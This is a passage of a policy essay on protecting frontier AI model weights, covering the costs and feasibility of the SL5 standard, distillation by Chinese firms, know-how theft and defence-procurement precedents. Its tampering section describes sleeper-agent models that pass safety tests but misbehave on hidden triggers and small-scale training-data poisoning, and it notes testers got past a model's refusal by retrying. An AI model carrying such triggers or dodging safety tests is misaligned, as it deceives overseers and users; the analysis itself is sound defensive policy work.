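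Putting secure sites in remote places could also drive engineers away. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The standard avoids this problem by allowing Red Zones in cities such as San Francisco, connected to distant data centres by encrypted links. Engineers would not have to move, but they would have to leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms.

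**Access.** People disagree about how many employees SL5's access rules would affect. Nevo told AI Frontiers that they would affect only small groups, because most employees don't need to read a frontier model's full weights. That is plausible if the aim is to protect only the weights, but the standard also covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. Any machine with network access to this material must be in a Red Zone. Only people with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort, including employees one clearance level down and technicians repairing a machine.

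A separate RAND report explains why know-how is much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its research methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that authorised testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, in October 2026 through weaknesses in outside companies' software. A company that wanted SL5 for its research methods would have to move conversations like those on Slack into the closed network. That would affect most of its researchers, so Nevo's description of small groups fits only the narrower goal of protecting weights.

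Public money can pay for rooms, escorts and spare computers, but it cannot restore the time a company loses. In return, the government could help companies build faster. Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a given level of security. A company that got its next data centre running six months sooner might accept slower research inside it. The exemptions would have drawbacks, for example for neighbours, but these would not appear in the government's budget.

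Slower research may harm the country less than it harms a company. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can accept frontier research below its maximum speed because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than its research lead of a few months. If that is right, delay is a weak national objection to SL5, though still a strong one for a company whose American rivals do not slow down.

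### What the companies can afford

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what a leading company could pay for security. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

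If SL5 costs $30 billion, a middling reading of "tens of billions", that is about 3.4 per cent of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend. A company that can make commitments that large can probably finance another $30 billion, so it would be hard for Anthropic to argue that it cannot afford SL5.

But the commitments are promises to pay others, and Anthropic will need its future revenue to meet them. Spread evenly over three years, a $30 billion programme would cost $2.5 billion a quarter, or about 15 per cent of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic counted it all as a current expense, its operating loss would rise from $567 million to about $3.1 billion. In practice the company would spread the cost of buildings over many years in its accounts, but it would still have to raise the cash.

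Ladish's guess of a third gives a larger number. Anthropic's operating costs in the quarter were about $17.6 billion, and a third of that is $5.9 billion, or more than $23 billion a year. Anthropic has grown so much since he guessed that its share is probably well below a third now, though a smaller developer's could still be that high.

None of this shows that Anthropic would choose to pay, because that also depends on what the company would gain. Suppose SL5 cost $30 billion and prevented $10 billion of expected losses to the company and $50 billion of expected harm to other people. The programme would benefit society overall but lose shareholders $20 billion, so the company would refuse however rich it was. A mandate could change that decision without a subsidy, and judging by its finances, the company would probably survive the expense.

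Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it was willing to lose money to get computing power sooner. If it paid for security that slows research, it would be spending money to move more slowly. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public. This may make it easier to raise $30 billion, but its new shareholders may object to spending that much on security that mostly benefits others.

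The companies' finances weaken the argument that they need public funding because they cannot afford better security. Two other arguments for public funding don't depend on those finances. Companies may have too little reason to pay for chip designs that everyone can use, and a law that slowed only American developers could help their foreign rivals.

### Could SL5 hold for two years?

All these estimates are based on the assumption that the protection would work. SL5 is meant to stop an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing spy networks and infrastructure. Some of its supporters hope that such an operation would fail 80 or 90 per cent of the time over two years. Some people with experience of high-security systems think no defence could achieve this for a file that a company uses every day. RAND's experts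 were just as divided.

The case for optimism depends on having many layers of defence. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of eight layers, and success against one does not help with the next, the chance of getting through all eight is about 0.4 per cent. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the attacker can bypass them all at once, perhaps by recruiting a senior engineer or tampering with a chip that every layer relies on, the overall chance of theft rises to just over 10 per cent. Adding a ninth layer would barely change it.

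Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge such weaknesses. They do not know whether private vetting can keep out spies, or whether suitable chips will be ready in time. The standard requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but the best screening methods do not yet work against sophisticated attackers. A company's own security chief would certify its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would give any meaningful assurance. A sceptic could add that companies will drop the most inconvenient measures and still call the result SL5.

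Models that serve customers are even harder to protect. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Cryptographers have had decades to test whether using a secret key millions of times reveals it, but AI developers have no comparable experience with model weights. The optimists' odds are therefore most plausible for a model that a company does not offer to customers.

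A defence that eventually fails can still be worth paying for. AI advances so quickly that a model stolen after 20 months may by then be little better than one anyone can download. Stronger defences also make each theft more expensive, so a state can attempt fewer of them, and they may stop weaker states altogether. Thiergart thinks companies can still reach SL5 in time if they make a great effort, but she is sure only that they can make attacks much more expensive. However, a spy who gets in after 20 months may stay and steal the next model too, so the company must also be able to find and remove intruders.

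Tests by government hackers would be the best evidence, and Nevo wants one every quarter, which would give eight in two years. If a top attacker had a 10 per cent chance of success each time, the defence would have a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight. If the attacker's chance were 25 per cent, the defence would have a 10 per cent chance. A government could therefore use a prototype to rule out a bad design before paying tens of billions for full-scale buildings, but it still couldn't be sure the design was good, even if the prototype passed every test for two years.

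## What a thief gains from stolen weights

Even a defence that works is worth its price only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen. If a foreign government can get a similar model some other way within a few months, guarding the weights gains the public only those months. A foreign company or government that wants an American model's abilities has four main routes to them:

| Route | What it provides | How fast that loses value | Does protecting weights block it? |
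|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The complete model, without the developer's filters | Within months, as rivals catch up | Yes |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills, added to the copier's own model | Within months | No, as long as the developer sells access |
| Waiting for an open-weight model | A complete model, legally and free | It is already some months behind | No |
| Stealing know-how | Methods for building better models | Weeks to years | Only slightly |

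### Distillation

Distillation requires customer accounts rather than a break-in, because the copier trains its own model on the answers it gets. The main official account is a September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory says distillation is the core of the firms' strategy.

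According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied skills such as legal work, writing and carrying out tasks as an agent. Moonshot copied software engineering and mathematics, and used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Alibaba copied coding, customer-service dialogue and image creation. MiniMax and StepFun mainly copied coding, and MiniMax also copied step-by-step reasoning. By mid-2026, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

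The firms got around American companies' bans on Chinese users by buying access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide their customers' identities. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once, and a MiniMax campaign with over 13 million exchanges.

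The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek did the copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-5 cannot have helped train the original R1, released months earlier, though it may have contributed to later versions. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Still, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported such copying separately, so the general claim is probably right.

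Distillation can be fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5. Moonshot may have collected its data before the suspension in June, but either way the copying took much less time than developing a frontier model.

But a company that copies a model from its answers can learn only what those answers reveal. A thief with Fable 5's weights would also have the hacking skills of Mythos 5, whereas Moonshot could question the model only through its filters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. The skills that the agencies list for DeepSeek, Moonshot,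 Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun include neither hacking nor biology, although they do include software engineering, which is a step towards hacking.

Developers can also subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, as the agencies recommend. Anthropic's leaked source code contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy its product. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that companies relying on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That may be partly wishful thinking, since Kimi K3 is a very good model. The law does little to deter distillation yet. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright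 or economic espionage prohibit it.

### Waiting for open-weight models

Anyone willing to wait can download an open-weight model similar to the stolen one. To measure the wait, researchers find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and count the months between their releases. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures the gap for hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing body, assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for a DeepSeek model.

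| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

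The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 led every other tested model at building the visible part of websites, but lagged far behind in hard mathematics. The joint government test found a clear gap in hacking, which matters more for public safety than web design. Some people think the gap has almost gone, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

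With a lag of six months, a thief who steals a model on the day it is released is about six months ahead of people who wait. If the break-in takes four months, the lead is only two months. But a spy who remains in the developer's network can take each new model as the company finishes it and stay six months ahead indefinitely. Keeping a thief from coming back is therefore worth much more than preventing a single theft.

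Six months can also matter more at some times than others. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps. A thief who stole one of those models that month would have gained far more than one who stole an ordinary update.

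Attackers can already do a lot with freely available models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Stealing an older model with the same skill would add nothing to that threat.

The open-weight lag also depends partly on distillation. If American companies stopped it, Chinese open-weight models would probably fall further behind, and stolen weights would stay valuable longer. This fits Anthropic's view that closing other routes makes stealing weights more attractive. A government that cracks down on distillation should therefore expect more attempts at theft.

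### Stealing know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion study to its work on weights, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new architectures, cheaper ways of training, and tricks for running a finished model faster.

They contrast the immediate ability of stolen weights with the "generative advantage" of an insight, which a thief can use in one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A rival that had stolen the method before its publication would have gained no working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

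Some insights are useful for only weeks, because other researchers soon find the same thing or something better. Others may last for years. At the threefold yearly gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, two years of methods that China lacked would amount to a ninefold gain. On paper, that would cancel out the ninefold American advantage in computing power that Parrack describes. In practice, Chinese researchers would have discovered many of the methods themselves, so China would gain less from stealing them.

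Ideas are harder to contain than files, partly because an employee can give one away in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said even the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. RAND counted 44 ways to steal insights. Six of them are not on its list for weights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, approaching former employees and getting current ones to talk. The experts thought even amateurs could manage some of the 44, such as using exposed passwords.

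A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reported. A foreign company can also learn the methods by hiring people who know them.

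RAND's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. It would also limit employees' foreign travel, check what they publish and require them to report personal relationships, as protection against ordinary state operations. It lists on-site housing as a measure against the most capable states. The experts disagreed about whether the extra security from such measures was worth it, but both sides mostly agreed that the measures would be very disruptive.

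Protecting weights helps a little to keep a developer's methods secret, because a thief can work out some of those methods from the weights. But a company could spend tens of billions of dollars protecting its weights and still lose much of its lead through conversations that reveal its methods. This is a strong reason to doubt that SL5 for weights alone would keep the United States ahead for long. The objection is weaker if the concern is a terrorist or criminal group, which can do little with a better training method unless it can also train a large model.

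### The chips to run a stolen model

A thief who has the weights still needs computers to run the model. Developers of closed models usually keep the models' sizes secret, but Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. If one AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, a working copy needs 15 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost about $47,000 a month.

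A serious criminal group could afford the computing to run one copy of a stolen model and use it to plan attacks or write malicious software. RAND's benchmark for such a group is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The group would still need to find a computing supplier that asked few questions and get the software working without the developer's help. Reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop these groups, so some might get the weights without a state's help.

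Criminals have less reason than a state to steal weights. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight models, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times. A gang that mainly attacks poorly defended companies can manage with open-weight models like these. It would gain from stolen weights mainly if it wanted to attack harder targets or if the stolen model had a dangerous skill that open-weight models lacked.

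A state may want to use a stolen model on a national scale, for example to automate AI research or run thousands of hacking operations. At 16 chips per copy, running 1,000 copies would take 16,000 chips. China could obtain that many. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and at an assumed $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000. But chips running the stolen model would not be available for training Chinese models. American export controls on chips therefore limit how much a state can do with stolen weights, but they do not make the theft pointless.

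A thief can also distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese developers could do this with an American model to get around the export controls. This would be easier than distillation through customer accounts because the developer could not ban the thief or filter or poison the model's answers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so the hardware barrier does not last long.

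### Models that nobody outside can use

The substitutes are much weaker for a model that the company has not released. Nobody can distil a model without access to it, and the open-weight lag measures only how long a state must wait after public release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models then take six months to catch up, the thief's advantage is nine months. The advantage could be longer for a model like Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release.

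AI Frontiers argues that China would remain a fast follower if it stole only released models, and would have to steal internal ones to reach the frontier. A stolen model is most valuable if it can do AI research, since the thief could use it to build the next one. Lohn adds that spies may want an unreleased model just to find out what it can do. When he testified in April, Anthropic was not offering Mythos to the public, so China would have had to steal it to test it.

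Protecting the weights does not prevent other leaks and thefts. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. Anyone who found that access could have queried the models without having their weights. Lohn also points out that AI developers hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws that their models have found, which a spy trying to break into American networks might want more than the models themselves.

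China's motives are mixed too. Lohn thinks Chinese companies are competing mainly to spread cheap, good-enough models around the world, while American companies compete to build the most capable ones. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and by April 2026 China had bought none of the advanced chips that the United States had recently agreed to sell. The government may also fear that a stolen model contains hidden behaviour planted by its developer. These are good reasons to doubt that China would run its economy on stolen American models, but an intelligence service could still study one in isolation or use it for hacking.

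### Tampering

A state attacker may prefer to tamper with a model rather than steal it. AI Frontiers describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only under particular conditions. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. Lohn cites later work in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger. None of these experiments shows that a spy has done this to a frontier developer.

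A download cannot replace this kind of access. A state that wants to sabotage the model used by American military networks has to reach that model or its training data. A partial substitute is to publish a free model with a hidden trigger and hope that people adopt it. Lohn told the commission that even major American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they can run them on their own servers. But the US military is unlikely to choose one for its most sensitive work.

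Although stolen weights lose value as rivals catch up, tampering can become more harmful over time, because a hidden trigger is more useful to an attacker when more people rely on the model. If the company uses the model to train its successors, the trigger may pass to them.

Measures against theft do not necessarily prevent tampering. A limit on how fast data can leave a building does not stop 250 poisoned documents from entering the training data. To prevent tampering, a company has to control who can change the weights and check where its training data comes from. The SL5 standard's screening of incoming data covers some of this, but not reliably. A government that pays only to stop weights from leaving would not address tampering.

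### Which models are most worth protecting

Protecting a model's weights is least valuable when the model is already on sale and customers can use its capabilities without restriction. Rivals can copy many of those capabilities by training their own models on its outputs, comparable open-weight models follow roughly four to eight months later, and some of the methods leak even if the weights are secure. The developer has commercial reasons to protect its lead during those months, but the public benefits less from it.

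Protecting weights has more public value when a publicly available model's filters block a dangerous skill, as Fable 5's do for hacking, because stealing the weights gives the thief that skill at once, while distillation apparently does not. The public value is highest for unreleased models that can do AI research, and for models on which governments or other essential services depend. A four-month lag in open-weight chatbots is therefore a poor reason to leave a model like "Model 2" or Mythos 5 at SL3.

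Lohn argues that the public has another reason to care, because if the United States provides AI companies with energy, finance and exemptions from regulation, it should not let China collect the benefits. Before developers receive that support, he wants Congress to demand assurances that they can protect their technology.

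## How defence procurement pays for contractors' security

The US government already demands such assurances from the companies that build its aircraft and missiles, and it pays for much of the security it requires. Those companies belong to the defence industrial base, a term that also covers the rules and money the state uses to keep them able to supply its armed forces. They guard their designs against the same intelligence services that threaten AI developers, but the arrangement would be harder to extend to frontier developers because the government buys very little of what they sell, whereas it buys most of what a large military contractor makes.

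### Classified work

Companies that handle classified information belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush set up in 1993. To join, a company needs a government agency, or a contractor already in the programme, to sponsor it for a particular piece of classified work. Having valuable secrets of its own is not enough. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks who owns and controls the company, and may require changes to keep foreign owners away from the work. Senior managers need security clearances, and the company must appoint people to oversee security and the detection of disloyal employees. If the company will keep classified material on site, DCSA must approve its storage and computers, and inspectors return to check them.

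The government pays for the background investigations of contractors' employees. Contractors pay for guards, safes and secure rooms, and recover much of that money through their contracts. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, estimated in the 2010s that contractors together spent a little over $1 billion a year on security. If Nevo's secure AI data centres cost $30 billion, that would equal more than two decades of this spending.

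The sealed rooms in the SL5 standard are modelled on those used for classified work, but joining the programme would not in itself protect a commercial model. The programme covers information that the government has classified, while the weights behind Claude or ChatGPT are private property that companies use to serve ordinary customers. Arnold's proposal to make dangerous models state secrets would change that, but would also bring much more secrecy.

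### Sensitive but unclassified work

Contractors do much of their work on ordinary office networks, which hold drawings, test results and manuals that are sensitive but not classified. To protect this information, the Defense Department relies on a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, from its supplement to the general federal purchasing rules. The clause requires contractors to meet 110 security requirements in a government standard, NIST SP 800-171. They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, keep the evidence for 90 days, and impose the same duties on subcontractors that handle the information. The department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.

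The clause does not apply to AI companies whose contracts are solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. When it does apply, it protects the department's information rather than the contractor's product, so an AI company could comply fully on the computers that hold Army documents while guarding its model weights much less carefully.

At first the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, was meant to check. The department's rule of October 2024 set out three levels and estimated what each would cost. These are the figures for companies too large to count as small businesses:

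| CMMC level | Requirements | Who checks | Official cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic measures | The company, every year | About $4,000 a year |
| 2 | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an outside assessor, depending on the contract | About $49,000 or $118,000 over three years |
| 3 | Those 110 and 24 more, against advanced attackers | Government assessors | $21.1 million to start and $4.1 million a year for the extra measures |

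The department estimated the total cost at about $4 billion a year for contractors and about $10 million for itself. For the first two levels, it counted the cost of assessment but not the cost of the security measures, because contractors were already legally required to take them. The $118,000 therefore covers only the assessment and gives little indication of what the security measures cost.

Level 3 is the better guide to real costs because its extra measures were new, but it is still far below SL5. The NIST standard is only one of the measures RAND listed for SL3, so a company with a Level 2 certificate has met only some of them.

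### The suspension of CMMC

The Defense Department had planned to start requiring outside certification under CMMC on 10 November 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). In July it suspended that step and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, but for now they mostly assess themselves, and the government checks a selection.

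The main complaint was that certification cost small companies too much. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said over half supported the pause and that CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". The outside assessors, who stood to lose business, asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department probably also paused the program because many businesses were struggling to meet existing standards.

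The complaint about cost is reasonable for a small supplier such as a machine shop. The official estimate for certifying a small company at Level 2 was about $105,000 over three years. That is $35,000 a year, or 3.5 per cent of sales for a company with $1 million in annual defence sales. A frontier developer with yearly revenue of $68 billion takes in $118,000 in less than a minute. Congress could therefore exempt small suppliers from outside inspection and still require it for AI developers.

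Davies's more general criticism, that compliance is a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security", does apply to AI. A three-year certificate would outlast several generations of AI models and much of the computing equipment they run on. By contrast, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department who ran CMMC in its early years, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

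### How contractors recover the cost

When the department was designing CMMC in 2019, Arrington told contractors that security was an allowable cost, meaning one they may charge to the government under a cost-based contract. Under such a contract, the government pays the actual cost of the work plus a fee.

The expense must be reasonable, and no rule or contract term may exclude it. It must also be allocable, which means the contractor can show how much of it belongs to the government's work. The wages of a guard who watches only a classified workshop are a direct cost of that workshop's contract. The cost of a security team that protects the whole company is overhead. The company pools its overhead and divides it among all its work, usually in proportion to a measure such as each contract's costs. Government auditors can examine both the size of the pool and how the company divides it.

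If an aerospace firm spends $100 million a year on security and 80 per cent of its business is cost-based government work, it can charge the government $80 million of that spending. An AI company might have annual revenue of $68 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four), spend $2 billion on security and have one government contract worth $200 million a year. That contract would be 0.29 per cent of its revenue. If the company divides its overhead by revenue, the contract's share of the security spending would be about $6 million.

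| | Aerospace firm | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly security spending | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Government's share of the business | 80% | 0.29% |
| Security cost the government could bear | $80 million | About $6 million |
| Left for the company and its other customers | $20 million | About $1,994 million |

The $6 million figure is generous because $200 million was only the ceiling for each of the contracts the Defense Department gave four leading AI developers in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The example also assumes a cost-based contract, but the department's announcement of OpenAI's award in June 2025 described a prototype agreement for a fixed amount. Under a fixed-price agreement, a company that spends another $6 million on security after signing earns $6 million less.

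Most government purchases of AI are even further from the aerospace model. US rules prohibit cost-based contracts for commercial products and services, so an agency buying an ordinary chatbot subscription pays a commercial price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1, which paid for no security. They probably hoped to win government customers who would pay more later.

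To recover 80 per cent of its security spending the way the aerospace firm does, the AI company would need about $54 billion a year in cost-based government work. That is about a quarter of the $219.4 billion that the House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would authorise for all military research, development and testing, according to the committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*. Government purchases of AI are growing but remain far below $54 billion a year.

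### Could the government buy the security directly?

The government could include security in its orders. If it wanted a separate copy of a model for secret work, it could pay for the sealed rooms, cleared staff and isolated computers the copy would need. It may already be paying for some of this. In May 2026, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put AI on the Defense Department's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

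This arrangement would help prevent tampering with the model that the armed forces use. It would do little against theft if the company kept the same weights on less secure machines for its other customers, because a spy would target those machines instead. An aerospace firm has less of this problem because it does not sell its newest fighter jet to the public.

The government could instead pay a higher price to any supplier that protected every copy. If this required another $2 billion a year in security in the example above, the company would lose money unless the price of its $200 million contract rose to about $2.2 billion. A government that wanted four competing suppliers might have to pay the extra $2 billion to each of them. RAND's model of authorising developers for federal use could therefore attract companies that need government business, but a developer with many private customers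 might prefer to give up the contract.

The government has more influence than revenue suggests, because approval for military use may help a company win other customers, and the Anthropic designation showed how far officials may go in a dispute with a supplier. But if the government uses that influence to make a company comply without paying any of its costs, the policy is closer to a mandate than to a subsidy.

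Like tax relief, cost recovery pays for some security that the company would have bought anyway. If the aerospace firm would have spent $60 million without any government requirement, the government pays $80 million while security spending rises by only $40 million. The government accepts this because it is buying aircraft and expects to cover the supplier's overhead. The arrangement would be poor value if the government only wanted security. Auditors may also struggle to tell necessary protection from waste.

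### Free services from the NSA

Free services are easier to extend to AI companies. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers defence contractors threat intelligence, scans of their public-facing systems for weaknesses, and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses. A company generally qualifies if it has a defence contract or subcontract, or handles non-public defence information. The amount of help does not depend on the company's accounting system or on how much it sells to the government.

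These services are most useful to small suppliers with few security staff. OpenAI can scan its own systems, so it would gain mainly from the threat intelligence.

Requiring a defence contract for eligibility makes less sense for AI. The government has reason to warn a developer of models with dangerous capabilities about a spy, whether or not the developer sells to the Pentagon. The partnerships in Trump's June memorandum avoid this problem because they are open to "willing" companies.

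### Stolen aircraft designs

The defence procurement system has not kept foreign spies out of contractors' networks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 fighter. According to the report, the hackers did not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers without an internet connection.

The theft of data on the C-17, a military transport aircraft made by Boeing, is better documented because it ended in a conviction. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two hackers in China to steal military data from American contractors. He told them which people and files to target and translated what they took. The hackers reported to their superiors that they had copied about 630,000 C-17 files at a cost of 2.7 million yuan (roughly $400,000).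 They had reasons to exaggerate their success, but the theft would have been cheap even at several times that price.

Subcontractors are often easier targets. In 2016 a hacker got into an Australian aerospace firm with about 50 employees and took some 30 gigabytes of data, including information on the F-35. Australian officials said the firm had one person running its computers and some systems still used default passwords such as "admin". AI companies have outside suppliers too, including cloud providers and the data-labelling firms whose contractors got a key to Anthropic's models.

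The deadline at the end of 2017 did not solve the problem. The *Washington Post* reported that in January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working for a US Navy research centre. The data were stored on an unclassified network and included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile.

These cases suggest that isolated networks protect secrets better than office networks, which supports the general design of SL5. But successful thefts of classified material are more likely to stay secret, so the public record probably makes classified systems look safer than they are. Cleared employees can also steal secrets. Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that does a great deal of classified work, when he took a large collection of NSA documents in 2013.

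### What the audits found

In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that ten contractors did not consistently apply the required security controls to their networks. Some neglected basic measures by not requiring a second proof of identity at login, allowing weak passwords or failing to fix known flaws. A further report in 2023, drawing on several years of audits, found many of the same weaknesses. Ten companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate for the whole industry.

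MorseCorp, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, shows how self-assessment can go wrong. In 2021 it scored itself 104 out of 110 against the NIST standard. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. (Scores can fall below zero because companies lose several points for missing some important controls.) MorseCorp did not correct its official score until June 2023, about a year after learning the result and three months after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

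The audits weaken the case for simply reimbursing AI companies for security. Many defence contractors could charge at least part of their security spending to the government and were contractually required to protect its data, yet some neglected ordinary precautions. More money might help a subcontractor on a tight fixed price, but a larger contractor that falsely tells the government it is secure also needs outside inspection. The suspension of outside certification is therefore a bad precedent for AI, even if the department was right to make certification cheaper for small firms.

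The contractors' record shows that a company can be part of the system and still be vulnerable to spying by a foreign state. It does not prove that these rules were useless, because nobody knows how many more designs spies would have stolen without them.

### Section 1513 and model weights

In December 2025, Congress took a step towards closing the gap around AI companies' own products. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and write it into contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026) called this an important first. The firm thinks the department buys enough that the new rules could become an informal standard for the wider market.

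U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying them. These include source code, model weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software. Its requirements apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department, which can include cloud providers.

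This is much broader than the older clause, which protects only the government's information. If the department uses a model that a company also sells to the public, the company's own copy of the weights seems to fall within the definition. The department could still choose a narrower rule, because Congress told it to tailor the requirements to each technology and task wherever practicable.

The framework has to address theft, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and insider threats. The wording on insiders mentions the department's own workforce but not the AI companies' employees. The omission may not matter, since the list is not exhaustive and the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security.

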